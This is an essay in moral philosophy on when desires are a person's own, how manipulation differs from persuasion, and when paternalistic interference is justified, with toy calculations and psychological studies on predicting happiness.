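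Philosophers often describe this endorsement as "identifying" with a desire, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the word is ambiguous. If it means only acknowledging that the desire is part of oneself, the smoker can identify with his craving, and the test is too easy to pass. If it means approving of the desire, the test is too hard. A woman may wish she were less competitive, but it would be odd to tell her that her competitiveness isn't really hers.

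A worse problem is that conditioning can produce both a desire and the person's endorsement of it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman whose society has taught her that women ought to be subordinate to men. When she reflects on her life, she judges it to be good and approves of her own submissiveness, so her submissive desires would count as her own if endorsement were enough.

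We could ask whether she also endorses the standards behind her approval. But she got those standards from somewhere too, so she would have to endorse them by further standards, and so on. In this regress of endorsement, either the checking never ends and no desire ever qualifies as anyone's own, or it ends at standards she hasn't checked.

Frankfurt answers that the endorsement must be wholehearted. Others say that a person may stop reflecting once she judges that more reflection would only confirm her view. This makes the stopping point less arbitrary, but it doesn't help with the subordinate woman. She can be wholehearted and correctly predict that more reflection won't change her view. More thorough conditioning makes both requirements easier for her to meet.

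Gerald Dworkin, whose theory resembles Frankfurt's, adds a requirement of "procedural independence", meaning that the person's reflection must be free from manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning. This requirement is surely right, but applying it means already knowing which social conditioning is unacceptable, which was the original question.

### Knowing a desire's history

In John Christman's test, the person learns how she came to have the desire and considers whether she can still accept it as hers or whether it now feels alien to her. She must do this without self-deception or anything else that impairs reflection. If she wouldn't reject the desire under these conditions, it is her own. She doesn't have to approve of it, so the competitive woman can pass.

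In an earlier version of his account, Christman asked whether a person would have resisted the process that gave her the desire. This test seems too strict. Suppose a surgeon discovers that she went into medicine to outdo her brother, whom their parents preferred. She is ashamed of her jealousy and would have resisted it if she had noticed it at the time. But she has loved the work for twenty years, and it would be absurd to conclude that her love of surgery isn't her own. Asking whether she now feels alienated from the desire gives a better answer.

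Both versions have trouble with a man whose school beat him until he came to love discipline, and who says the beatings did him good. He knows this history and doesn't object to it, but he judges the beatings by the values they gave him. Christman can reply that the beatings damaged the man's ability to reflect, but would then need evidence of the damage besides the man's opinion of his school. Such evidence could come from finding out whether he can state the case against beating children, imagine having gone to a gentler school, or change his mind about anything else he learned there.

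Some philosophers, including Bernard Berofsky, think autonomy consists only in being able to deliberate and respond to reasons, and they don't require people to endorse their desires. This avoids the regress, because an ability isn't another attitude that a person would have to endorse.

### Informed and authentic satisfaction

On L. W. Sumner's theory of well-being, a person's life goes well to the extent that she is authentically happy with it. She is happy with her life if she is satisfied with it by her own standards. Her happiness is authentic if she would still be satisfied knowing the relevant facts, and if she has been able to form and question those standards for herself, without indoctrination.

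The women Nussbaum describes seem to have lacked information. After the government programme, they became much more discontented and began asking the local authorities for clean water, which suggests that their earlier contentment depended on not knowing what they were missing. An awareness programme is also an outside influence, so someone could ask why the new discontent should be more authentic than the old contentment. One answer is that the women could check much of what they heard against their own and their children's illnesses.

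But information can also destroy satisfaction that seems authentic. Suppose a man is happy in his marriage, and someone offers him an accurate record of every impatient thought his wife has had about him in thirty years. Reading it might make him miserable, but that is a poor reason to say his present happiness isn't his own. Sumner therefore needs a way to decide which facts are relevant.

Information doesn't solve the problem of adaptive preferences either. It would correct a fox who thinks the grapes are sour, but it wouldn't change the desires of a fox who knows they are sweet and has lost his appetite for them. To decide whether the second fox's contentment is authentic, Sumner has to say which influences leave a person's standards her own, but then he faces the same regress as Frankfurt.

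### Content and options

A person could pass any of these tests while wanting to be a servant all her life. Some feminist philosophers object that the content of certain desires shows a lack of autonomy. As Khader explains, Natalie Stoljar holds that women don't act autonomously when they act on internalised oppressive norms, such as the idea that a woman's worth lies mainly in her beauty. To apply a test like this, we look for a belief that the person matters less than others. We don't have to trace a chain of endorsements to see that a woman who approves of her own subordination fails.

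Khader objects that boys and girls learn such norms in the same way. Suppose a boy learns that men should earn wages, and his sister learns from the same people that women shouldn't. Something is wrong with what the girl believes, but it is odd to say that her belief is less her own than her brother's is his. Content tests also overlook desires that are admirable but planted, such as Vera's love of physics. So a desire's content seems better evidence of whether it is good for someone than of whether it is hers.

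Other tests depend on whether a person's circumstances allowed her to live differently. Wall quotes one from Raz, which requires options that let a person use, throughout her life, all the capacities that humans have an innate drive to use. These include moving about, stimulating the senses and engaging the imagination, the affections and the mind. Wall objects that the Old Order Amish would pass because they can do all of this, even though he is sure that their community doesn't support autonomy. A longer list of capacities might fix this.

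A woman might have only one way of life open to her, but one she would have picked from a hundred. Her life may lack autonomy, as Ana's would if her uncle arranged everything for her, but her desire for that life could be as much her own as anyone's. So a lack of options is better evidence of whether a life is autonomous than of whether a desire is authentic.

Wall describes the reverse case, in which someone's mind is in perfect order, by whatever psychological standard we prefer, but another person controls them through manipulation. Suppose Paul's brother screens his post, chooses whom he meets and tells him true news in an order that serves the brother's aims. Paul weighs what he hears sensibly and endorses every conclusion he reaches, but these are always the conclusions his brother wants. Wall would say that Paul isn't living on his own terms, and we couldn't discover this by examining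 only how Paul's mind works. Christman's test handles this case better than Frankfurt's because it depends on what Paul would think if he knew what his brother had been doing.

### The Delta, the believer and the opera-goer

The tests disagree most clearly when we apply them to three people whom others have influenced in very different ways. One of Huxley's Deltas hates books because nurses gave him electric shocks when he was a baby. Ruth's parents raised her in a strict religion, and at nineteen she wants to keep practising it. Omar had no interest in opera until he was forty, when his friend Lena started taking him, and he now buys his own tickets.

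| Test | The Delta's hatred of books | Ruth's faith | Omar's love of opera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement on reflection | His own, if he can reflect on it at all | Her own | His own |
| No rejection once the history is known | Not his own, but only if his conditioning has impaired his reflection | Her own, unless her upbringing left her unable to consider doubts | His own |
| Informed and authentic satisfaction | Not his own | Depends on what she knows and whether she could question it | His own |
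| Content | No objection, unless the test also rules out desires that stunt a person | Depends on what the religion teaches about her worth | His own |
| Options | Not his own | Depends on whether she could leave | His own |

Frankfurt's test wrongly counts the Delta's hatred of books as his own. The World State conditions him in his sleep to approve of his life, so if he can reflect at all, he will be glad that he hates books. The narrow content test also fails to rule this desire out, because hating books doesn't imply that he matters less than other people.

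The verdicts on Ruth depend on details of her upbringing. If her religion teaches that wives must obey their husbands, she fails the content test however carefully she has thought about it. If it treats women as equals but her family would never speak to her again if she left, she passes the content test, but her options are poor. At nine she couldn't have reflected as Frankfurt and Christman require, so their tests would hardly have applied to her. Her parents couldn't have avoided shaping her by waiting until she was old enough to reflect, because a childhood without religion would have shaped her too.

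If Ruth has read the critics of her religion, knows people who have left, and can imagine leaving herself, her faith seems to be her own in a way that the Delta's hatred of books is not. She was taught as early as he was and had no more say in what she was taught, but her upbringing left her able to question it. His conditioning prevents him from opening a book to find out whether he is right to hate books. Whether a person can revise a desire explains this difference better than whether they endorse it.

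The ability to reconsider a desire and give it up for good reasons can't be all that makes it one's own, since most parents couldn't stop loving their children whatever reasons anyone gave them, and nobody thinks their love is less their own. The ability also comes in degrees. If Vera can give up a theory in physics but can't even wonder whether she would be happier without Tom, her opinions about physics would be more fully her own than her marriage is.

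### Manipulation, persuasion and education

Omar passes every test, but suppose Lena had a plan. She needed someone to share the cost of her season tickets and knew Omar was lonely after his divorce. She took him to dinner before each performance and never mentioned the tickets. Whether she manipulated him depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that.

According to Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who write about online manipulation, manipulators covertly influence people's decisions by targeting weaknesses in how those people decide. Their account also requires intention, which makes it harder to apply to AI systems. Persuasion is different because it is done in the open, and someone who offers an argument wants the other person to notice it. A teacher may not explain the purpose of a counting game to a small child, but she could explain it later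 and the child would still be able to count. Lena's behaviour looks bad by this standard, since she hid what she was doing and why.

However, people can sometimes see that they are being manipulated. Suppose Marta sighs whenever Ana mentions the farm, and says she will probably spend Christmas alone. Ana knows that Marta is trying to make her feel guilty, and she feels guilty anyway.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends another account, on which an influence is manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Persuaders give reasons, and good teachers train children to assess reasons. The nurses who shocked the Delta did neither, so this account gives a more direct reason to condemn them than the others do. But a warm smile doesn't engage anybody's deliberation either, and most smiles aren't manipulative. Manipulators can also use a person's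 reasoning. If Marta told Ana about six farms that had failed and left out forty that had done well, everything she said would be true, and it would mislead Ana only because Ana draws sensible conclusions from what she hears.

It may be more accurate to say that manipulators exploit weaknesses, such as loneliness, exaggerated guilt or misplaced trust. This covers both of Marta's tactics. It also helps distinguish persuasion from manipulation, because a good argument should work at least as well on someone calm and well informed, while manipulation usually works less well on them. Good education leaves people with fewer such weaknesses. On this view, Lena manipulated Omar if he went along because he was lonely, but not if he went because a friend's enthusiasm is usually a good reason to try something.

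This account needs a list of weaknesses, and people will disagree about what belongs on it. A café manager who puts fruit beside the till takes advantage of customers' inattention, yet few of them would feel manipulated. The account is also of little help with the Delta, because a baby has no judgement to exploit.

Robert Noggle avoids some of these disputes by looking at the influencer's own standards. In his view, a manipulator tries to make people's beliefs, desires or feelings fall short of what he himself thinks they should be. If Ruth's parents taught her to fear hell because they were afraid of it themselves, they weren't manipulating her. But a preacher who didn't believe in hell and taught her to fear it to fill the collection plate would be manipulating her.

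Noggle's distinction between the parents and the preacher is real, but it may not affect whether Ruth's faith is her own. Sincere parents can frighten a child so badly that she never dares to question what they taught her, and her faith would then be less her own even though nobody had manipulated her. A desire that began in manipulation can also become one's own later. If Lena confesses about the season tickets, and Omar laughs and renews his, then his love of opera is his own.

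## When may people be protected from choices that cost them happiness?

Ana's wish for the farm is her own by any reasonable test, because she knows how she came to have it, has listened to the case against it, and could still give it up. So her friends can't justify stopping her by saying that the desire isn't really hers. If they stopped her, they would be overruling her for the sake of her happiness.

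If autonomy is a component of well-being, Ana's friends would harm her by stopping her, even though they are trying to help. The harm might still be worth it, as the pain of an operation can be. On this balancing view, her friends may stop her if she would gain more than she would lose. On the authority view, the decision is hers, and nobody else may make it for her, however much she would gain.

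The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a more extreme claim about well-being, that infringing someone's autonomy can never make them better off, just as putting them in an experience machine can't. If that were true, balancing would always favour leaving people alone. But the claim is hard to believe when a seat-belt law irritates a driver for a few seconds a day and then saves them from paralysis.

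### How sure does a protector need to be?

Suppose someone is deciding whether to block a friend's choice because they predict it would make her less happy. Under the formula used for Ana, a point of autonomy is worth half a point of happiness, so if blocking the choice takes away three points of autonomy, that loss lowers the friend's well-being by 1.5 points. The choice itself would lower her happiness by 4 points if the prediction is right, which has probability p, and raise it by 4 points if the prediction is wrong.

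Blocking therefore saves her 4 points with probability p and costs her 4 points with probability 1 − p. The expected gain in happiness is:

4p − 4(1 − p) = 4(2p − 1)

Blocking makes her better off on average only if this is more than 1.5. That requires p to be more than about 0.69, so a protector who is right two times out of three does more harm than good.

If only 1 point of happiness is at stake, blocking never helps, because it saves at most 1 point and takes away 1.5. Ana's friends are in this position. Their prediction is certain to be right, but on the earlier numbers she would lose only 1 point of happiness by leaving. In general, blocking helps only if p, the probability that the prediction is right, is more than 1/2 + c/(2s), where s is the happiness at stake and c is the well-being lost through the interference.

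The numbers are invented, but changing them one at a time shows which assumptions drive the result.

| Assumption | Blocking helps if p is above |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.69 |
| Autonomy has no value of its own | 0.50 |
| Blocking costs 3 points instead of 1.5 | 0.88 |
| 8 points of happiness are at stake | 0.59 |
| 1 point of happiness is at stake | never |
| If the prediction is wrong, the choice makes no difference to happiness | 0.38 |

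The last row matters most in practice, because there a protector may interfere even when the prediction is more likely to be wrong than right. Seat belts fit this row, since a driver who would never have crashed loses hardly any happiness by wearing one. Jobs and marriages fit the original numbers much better, since someone whose friends wrongly keep her from a farm loses the happiness she would have had there.

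When a government passes a law, p can also stand for the share of people about whom the prediction is right. If p is 0.8, a ban makes 80 in every 100 people better off by 2.5 points each (the 4 points of happiness minus the loss of autonomy) and the other 20 worse off by 5.5 points. The total is positive, but it would be false to tell those 20 people that the ban was for their own good. The government has made them worse off to benefit others, and it needs to explain why that is fair.

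On the authority view, the calculation is irrelevant, because even a protector who was certain to be right and could do the person a lot of good would still be making a decision that belongs to that person.

### Mill's principle and soft paternalism

Mill's liberty principle is the best-known rule that forbids weighing an adult's freedom against his own good. Under this principle, society may use its power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others, and his own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant".

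Mill's most persuasive argument for the principle is that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, while officials have to apply general assumptions to cases they know little about. He concludes that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place, which means that p is usually low.

Gerald Dworkin points out that an argument of this kind can establish only a presumption against interference. If officials can identify cases where they are very likely to be right and a great deal is at stake, the argument gives them no reason to hold back. Mill could reply that officials who may make exceptions will make too many, so a strict rule against interference works better. But some exceptions, such as requiring seat belts, don't seem hard to identify. Dworkin also finds in Mill an argument based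 on the absolute value of free choice, and thinks even this argument allows some paternalism.

Mill would let a passer-by seize a man who is about to step onto a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. Mill says this doesn't really infringe the man's liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man doesn't desire to fall into the river. But if the bridge is merely risky, only the man can judge whether crossing is worth the risk, so others should warn him but not stop him.

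Feinberg developed this idea into a theory of soft paternalism in *Harm to Self* (1986). He reasons that an involuntary choice doesn't express the person's will, so preventing it is more like protecting him from somebody else than like overruling him. This explains why we may stop someone from crossing the unsafe bridge, without giving anyone authority over informed adults. Feinberg also sets a higher standard of voluntariness for choices that are more dangerous or harder to reverse, so a whim is enough for ordering a strange dish but not for giving away a kidney.

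It is hard to say when a choice is informed and voluntary. Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, observes that people often "sort of know" the relevant facts. A motorcyclist can recite the risk of a head injury without having vividly imagined living with one. If this makes his choice uninformed, soft paternalists may overrule almost any choice, but if it doesn't, they can't justify the helmet laws that many of them accept.

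Feinberg would reject those laws but let the state require motorcyclists to take a safety course and then decide about helmets for themselves. The philosopher Jason Hanna thinks this compromise is unstable, as Cohen explains in a review of Hanna's *In Our Best Interest* (2018). If the state may force unwilling riders to take the course for their own good, it may sometimes act against people's wishes for their own good. If it may not, Feinberg must reject the course as hard paternalism too.

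Hanna seems right that the course isn't different in principle from a helmet law, at least for a rider who already knows everything it teaches. But the course takes up one Saturday, whereas a helmet law takes the decision away for as long as he rides. Soft paternalism may be more convincing as a guide to which interferences are minor than as an absolute limit on interference.

### The insult in overruling someone

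Ana might be offended by friends who are right, and neither Mill's worry about mistakes nor Feinberg's test explains why. Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher of law, offered an explanation in a 2000 paper. She thinks paternalists substitute their own judgement for someone else's, on a matter that is properly that person's business, because they regard their judgement as better. This needn't involve force, so on her account the landowner who won't rent to Ana for fear that she would be unhappy is being paternalistic after all.

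The political philosopher Jonathan Quong makes a related argument in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011). He agrees with John Rawls that free and equal citizens have the capacity to form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. A paternalist treats someone as less than an equal by judging that she won't use this capacity well enough in a particular case. This would explain why a wise and affectionate friend can still wrong Ana, and why she could reasonably object even if the friend's plan worked.

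Hanna replies that a paternalist can accept that Ana has this capacity and doubt only that she will always use it prudently. According to Cohen, Hanna gives the example of teachers who require adult students to hand in early drafts of their papers. The students are able to plan their own work, but some of them won't. Laws against injustice also reflect doubts about how people will behave when left to themselves, and they don't seem to insult anyone. Hanna adds that any insult there once was in seat-belt laws has faded for nearly everybody. Conly goes further and denies that it is disrespectful to estimate someone's abilities accurately.

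But acting on an accurate judgement can still be insulting. A man may have terrible taste in women, but his parents would be treating him as a child if they vetoed his fiancée. The insult also seems to depend on whether the protector singles anyone out. Legislators who require seat belts must wear them too, and the law reflects a weakness everyone shares. Ana's friends would be judging her in particular, and about how she should live, so the insult argument is much stronger against them than against most safety laws.

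Quong treats paternalism as wrong in itself but allows that something important enough could justify it. He would therefore also weigh considerations, but he would weigh a wrong done to Ana against a benefit to her, and a wrong can count heavily even when the person hardly suffers from it.

### Two defences of hard paternalism

Conly thinks governments should ban cigarettes, limit how much debt people can take on and require them to save more. Her argument starts from evidence that people are bad at choosing how to reach their own goals. If a friend is about to drink antifreeze, thinking it's a sports drink, you will grab his arm even if he doesn't believe your warning. She thinks many everyday choices are like this. People want to live long and healthy lives, but they misjudge risks, give in to temptation and put off changing their habits. Explaining the facts often isn't enough, because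 they already know them.

She would allow a coercive measure only if it prevents something that really conflicts with people's own long-term goals, it works, its benefits outweigh its material and psychological burdens, and no other measure would achieve the same result more efficiently.

Her clearest example is New York City's ban on added trans fats in restaurants, which began in 2008. Trans fats increase the risk of heart disease. City officials first spent a year encouraging restaurants to stop using them, but afterward half of the restaurants they could check still used them in oils or spreads, the same share as before. The ban reduced use from 50 percent of restaurants to less than 2 percent. Hardly anybody lost anything they valued, because nobody has a particular taste for trans fats and cooks can replace them without spoiling the food.

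Conly is much more doubtful about a 2010 proposal to stop New Yorkers from using food stamps, a form of public aid, to buy sweetened drinks. They could still buy the drinks with cash, or switch to orange juice, which has at least as many calories. Many people enjoy these drinks, and a rule that applies only to people on food stamps sends a message about those people rather than about the drinks.

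She also rules out paternalism about careers and marriages, because nobody knows enough to predict who will succeed or be happy, and people lose a great deal when they can't pursue the work or the person they love. In Ana's case the prediction is correct, so the remaining objections are that loss and the requirement that paternalists serve a person's own ends. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes judgements that are mistaken by the person's own standards, including those of her ideal self, from judgements that are mistaken only by outside standards. A man who drinks antifreeze is mistaken by his own standards, but Ana isn't, because she knows she will be less happy and wants to direct her own work anyway.

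If autonomy is a component of well-being, Conly's test is incomplete, because it counts how people feel about losing a choice but not the loss itself if they don't notice it. Including that loss would make little difference to the verdict on trans fats, because almost no one was exercising any judgement about them. It would matter more for alcohol or food that people enjoy and think about, and it could reverse the verdict wherever the health gain is small.

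Hanna's position is broader than Conly's. According to Cohen, Hanna holds that advancing someone's interests is always a valid reason to intervene, and that intervening is permissible when it is in the person's best interest overall and wrongs nobody else. Hanna argues that many familiar objections to paternalism apply only when it is done badly. If American drug laws are especially hard on people of colour, that is a reason to object to discriminatory laws, not to paternalism itself. He can also accept that autonomy is part of a person's interests, in which case his view becomes the balancing view.

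Against this, Cohen borrows an example from the philosopher William Glod of someone who wants the freedom to fail. She doesn't want to fail, but she would rather make her own mistakes than have others save her from them. If this is a view about what is good for her, Hanna can give it weight and still hold that a large enough benefit outweighs it. For Cohen's objection to work, it has to be a demand that others not take her welfare into account without her consent. That is a reasonable demand, but Hanna has rejected it from the start, so the example mostly shows where Cohen and Hanna disagree. Cohen also acknowledges that anyone who makes the demand consistently has to give up paternalistic reasons for compulsory pensions and prescription-only medicines.

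### Wilkinson on public health

Conly assumes that people who eat badly are usually failing to get what they want. Wilkinson (2025) argues in *The Ethics of Public Health Paternalism* that no one has shown this about any unhealthy habit except smoking. He also finds that many public health taxes and restrictions neither reduce inequality nor save on medical costs, though campaigners sometimes defend them on those grounds. The best case for these measures is paternalistic, and he thinks it often fails because campaigners overvalue health, undervalue autonomy and exaggerate the influence of addiction and marketing.

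Health is one good among others, so a person who eats more cake than her doctor recommends may be making a sensible trade. To show that she would be better off eating less, we would have to know how much health matters in her life and what mistake she is making. In the University of Auckland's *Do public health measures really make us happier?* (2025), Wilkinson says that such evidence is often poor or conflicting. He concludes only that many interventions "have not been justified", and he doesn't think paternalism towards adults is always wrong. Kenner and Story's (2026) review of *The Ethics of Public Health Paternalism* notes that Wilkinson's main targets are measures that remove unhealthy options or make them more costly.

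*Social justice for adults with high body weight*, a systematic review, summarises another of Wilkinson's arguments, about poverty. He sees little evidence that most disadvantaged people are acting against their own long-term preferences. They may have higher rates of obesity because they have fewer good options. If so, a tax or a limit on fast-food outlets would leave them with even fewer.

The break-even calculation supports Wilkinson in placing the burden of proof on those who want to intervene, even though nobody has shown that these choices are sensible either. If we have no idea whether someone is making a mistake, p is 0.5, the expected gain in happiness is zero, and only the loss of autonomy remains. But if that loss is very small, p has to be only slightly above 0.5 to justify intervening. A tax of a few pence on a sugary drink hardly affects most buyers' control over their own lives,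 so modest evidence could be enough to justify the tax, though not a ban.

### Do nudges manipulate people?

The economist Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein wanted to help people choose better without taking choices away. They call their approach libertarian paternalism and its methods nudges. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they define a nudge as any aspect of how choices are presented that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives. For example, a cafeteria might put fruit at eye level, or an employer might enrol everyone in the pension scheme and let them opt out. Automatic enrolment increases saving because many people never get round to opting in.

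Thaler and Sunstein's best argument is that some nudging is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and a pension plan has to set a default for people who don't fill in the form. Thaler and Sunstein also aim only at what people themselves want. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein accepts not only nudges but also some mandates and bans, such as compulsory seat belts.

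Critics object that many nudges are manipulative because they rely on people's failings. Automatic enrolment works largely because people stick with what they already have, even when something better is easily available. In another case, payments for office coffee rose after someone hung a painting of eyes above the pot, though most workers either hadn't noticed the painting or hadn't connected it with paying. Conly objects that nudges neither respect people's ability to reason nor stop them from smoking.

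The objection doesn't apply to every nudge. Thaler and Sunstein's broad definition includes warnings and calorie counts, which give people reasons. For other nudges, a good test is whether the person would reject the influence if she knew about it, and whether it would then stop working. Automatic enrolment might well pass. In a study of end-of-life care, Loewenstein and colleagues told people that a default had been chosen because defaults are usually effective, and this didn't weaken its effect. The test requires more than that officials announce what they are doing. If a government announced that it would put subliminal health messages in television programmes, viewers still couldn't notice and resist each message.

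People aren't very reliable judges of what is manipulative. Fox and Tannenbaum found that Americans on the left tended to support nudges when the examples served liberal aims and oppose the same methods when they served conservative ones, and that those on the right did the reverse. So people who feel that a nudge is manipulative may partly dislike its purpose.

### Protecting future autonomy

Some choices, such as taking a drug that destroys the mind, would leave a person less able to choose later. Suppose the drug would reduce someone's autonomy from 6 to 2 for twenty years, while stopping her would reduce it by one point for a few months. Even someone who cared only about how much autonomy she has over her lifetime would want to stop her. But on the authority view, the choice is still hers, because respecting autonomy is different from producing as much of it as possible.

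This argument can easily justify too much. Money brings options, so Ana's friends could claim that keeping her in a job with a good pension protects her future autonomy. To avoid this, we should limit the argument to choices that damage a person's ability to choose or hand it over to somebody else, and exclude those that only reduce her options. The argument would then not apply to Ana, who will be poorer on the farm but just as capable of running her life.

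Addiction is harder to classify. Nicotine leaves a smoker's reasoning intact but makes one desire very hard to resist. A smoker who wishes he didn't want to smoke loses some control over his life, and Conly thinks most smokers are probably like him. A ban would help him do what he already wants, but it would also overrule a smoker who has thought about the risks and likes smoking. Measures that mostly affect the reluctant smoker, such as free help with quitting, avoid much of this problem, as do measures that keep teenagers from starting.

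Mill thought that in the extreme case where a man sells himself into slavery, the law should treat the contract as void. He reasoned that we let a man decide how to live because we value his liberty, but a man who sells himself gives up all future liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him decide.

Some people have good reasons even for selling themselves into slavery. A father might do it to pay for his daughter's operation, and a court that refused to recognise the contract would take away his only way to save her. People also often give up part of their future liberty, as soldiers do when they enlist. Mill's argument is strongest for slavery because a slave gives up all his liberty and can never get it back. When a bargain is more limited or easier to leave, less future autonomy is at stake and there is more reason to respect the decision.

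Shiffrin's work suggests a non-paternalistic reason for refusing to enforce the contract. She argues that courts may decline to enforce grossly unfair contracts because they don't want to help one party exploit the other. A judge may refuse to return a runaway slave because she is unwilling to use the state's power on his master's behalf, without claiming to know what is good for him. By the same reasoning, Ana may sign her imagined thirty-year lease and keep to it if she likes, but a court needn't force her to stay.

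### Binding oneself in advance

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He stops his crew's ears with wax and tells them to tie him to the mast, and to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he hears the song, he begs, and they tie him tighter.

The crew act against what Ulysses wants at the time, but on his own orders. He foresaw this situation and decided what should happen in it, so it would be odd to say that they are replacing his judgement with their own. Tying him up also gives him more control over his life, because without the ropes he could not both hear the song and survive. People make similar arrangements when they ask a casino to ban them, or when employees join a scheme called Save More Tomorrow and commit part of their future pay rises to a pension.

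The right response is much less clear when a person changes his mind without an influence like the Sirens' song. Parfit imagined a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit a great estate and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to, and in middle age he does ask.

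The older man has had twenty more years to think and disagrees with his younger self, whereas Ulysses was bewitched. The man's wife must either keep her promise and respect a decision he no longer holds, or break it and ignore the request he cared about most. The case for holding him to his word would be weaker if he had given it only for his own good, but the peasants may have a claim by now. In Ulysses's case, nobody else would suffer much if his crew released him too soon, as long as they kept rowing.

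So others have the best reason to hold someone to a commitment he made for his own benefit when he predicted a temporary state that would distort his judgement, is now in that state, and can reconsider once it has passed. Ulysses meets all three conditions, and the man who sells himself into slavery meets none. If Ana, at twenty-five, had made her friends promise never to let her leave a secure job, that promise wouldn't justify stopping her now, because nothing is distorting her judgement.

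Actual consent in advance also differs greatly from the consent that some philosophers attribute to people. Contractualists defend some kinds of paternalism on the ground that everyone with suitable knowledge and motivation would agree to them. For example, people who know that they discount the future might agree to a seat-belt law. This argument is plausible for rules that protect nearly everybody and impose little burden. But Ana has the relevant knowledge and refuses, so her friends can't claim that a better-informed Ana would have agreed.

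### Which means should come first?

People who want to protect someone from a choice usually have several ways to do it, and it matters which they try first. The table ranks six of these by how much they tend to interfere with a person's autonomy, from least to most.

| Means | Effect on the choice | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Gives the person facts to use | People often know the facts already |
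| Advice | Adds someone else's judgement | Turns into pressure if repeated |
| Delay | Postpones the choice | Opportunities may disappear |
| Default | Settles the matter for those who do nothing | Often relies on inattention |
| Tax | Makes an option more expensive | Can amount to a ban for the poor |
| Prohibition | Removes the option | Also stops people who are choosing well |

Information comes first because it improves a person's own judgement. Mill would have required sellers to label poisons because he thought no buyer could want to be ignorant of the danger. Delays rank above defaults here because they give people time to think, whereas defaults are most effective on people who don't. This order is debatable, since people can opt out of a default at once but have to sit through a waiting period. Mill thought a tax meant to discourage drinking differed from a ban only in degree, because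 it is a ban for anyone who can't afford the higher price.

Milder means, such as advice, can be better than blocking a choice even if they don't always work. Suppose the protector in the earlier calculation is right with probability 0.8. Blocking the choice adds 2.4 points of happiness on average and takes away 1.5 points of autonomy, a net gain of 0.9. Advice takes away no autonomy, so it does better than blocking if it changes the friend's mind more than three times in eight. Advice may do even better than this, because she knows things about herself that the protector doesn't and is more likely to ignore the advice when it is wrong.

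Conly warns against assuming that gentler methods are always preferable. Some people would rather live with a ban than have others constantly hector them about their choices, and a ban on a dangerous additive spares shoppers a decision that few of them want to make. A secret default can also interfere with a person's judgement more than an open tax, because she can at least argue against the tax. New York tried persuasion for a year before it banned trans fats, and the ban took almost nothing away from diners.

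Ana's friends have already given her the information and their advice. They could also ask her to wait a month before she signs the lease. If she agreed, the delay would do her little harm as long as the landowner held the farm for her. But she has worked on a farm for two summers and gone through the figures, so she is unlikely to learn much in a month. If she still wants to go after that, her friends could do nothing more except stop her, and she would then lose more than she gained in happiness.

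## Can an outsider tell which choices are mistakes?

Ana's friends know she will be less happy on the farm only because that is a premise of the example. Real friends and governments have to rely on their own judgement, and if they are wrong too often, they do more harm than good. Protecting people from their own choices makes them happier only if they misjudge what will make them happy and the protector judges better. Evidence that people make errors doesn't show that a protector would judge better, because someone can be bad at predicting her own feelings and still be better at it than anybody else.

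### Errors in predicting happiness

Research by the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson suggests that people overestimate how strongly, and for how long, events will affect their feelings. In a study they published with colleagues in 1998, assistant professors expected getting or being denied tenure (a permanent post) to affect their happiness for years. But people who had already been denied tenure were not reliably less happy than those who had got it. Gilbert and Wilson think people forget how well they come to terms with disappointments, and how much of their lives stays the same afterward.

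Linda Levine and colleagues objected in 2012 that many of these studies ask participants to predict how they will feel about an event, but later ask them how they feel in general. A woman who has lost an election may be as disappointed about it as she expected, and still be in a good mood because her sister is visiting. When the two questions matched, people predicted the strength of their feelings fairly well. Gilbert and Wilson replied that other studies had used matching questions and still found the error, so its size remains in dispute.

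Even a large error of this kind needn't lead to bad choices. If someone overestimates every joy and every hardship by half, she will still rank her options correctly. The error does damage when it affects one option more than another, for example if she exaggerates the pain of leaving a job but not the tedium of staying. Protectors can make the same error, as when a friend predicts years of loneliness because he forgets how well people adapt.

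Other people can still have useful evidence. In a 2009 experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, women predicted how much they would enjoy a short date with a man. They predicted more accurately when they knew how another woman had rated her date with him than when they had seen his photograph and profile. The other woman could help because she had already dated him, and she supplied only information.

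### Letting a coin decide

It is hard to tell whether people make large decisions well, because those who quit a job or leave a partner differ in many ways from those who stay. Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, addressed this problem with a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a simulated coin, with one side for making a change and the other for leaving things as they were. In about a year the site collected 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job. Levitt surveyed the participants two and six months later.

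On important decisions, such as whether to quit a job, end a relationship or go back to school, people who tossed "change" were 11 percentage points more likely to make the change than people who tossed "stay". Because chance alone determined who was in each group, Levitt could estimate the effect of making a change by comparing the groups' later happiness. His estimates imply that after six months the "change" group was happier by about 0.24 points on a ten-point scale. If the whole difference came from the 11 in 100 people whose behaviour the toss altered, they gained an average of 0.24 ÷ 0.112, or about 2.2 points, by making the change.

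At two months the estimated gain was only about half a point and could easily have been due to chance. For smaller decisions, such as whether to diet or get a tattoo, making the change had no clear effect on happiness at either date.

Levitt reasons that people who are truly undecided should, on average, end up equally well off whichever option they choose. Since those who made a change ended up happier, he concludes that people may be too cautious about changing their lives. This doesn't quite follow if people care about things besides happiness. A man could be undecided because he expects to be happier if he leaves his wife but thinks he ought to stay. But Levitt also found that making a change left people much more likely to say they had decided correctly, and that they would make the same choice again if they knew exactly how it would turn out. That makes it more plausible that many of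 them had misjudged the change beforehand.

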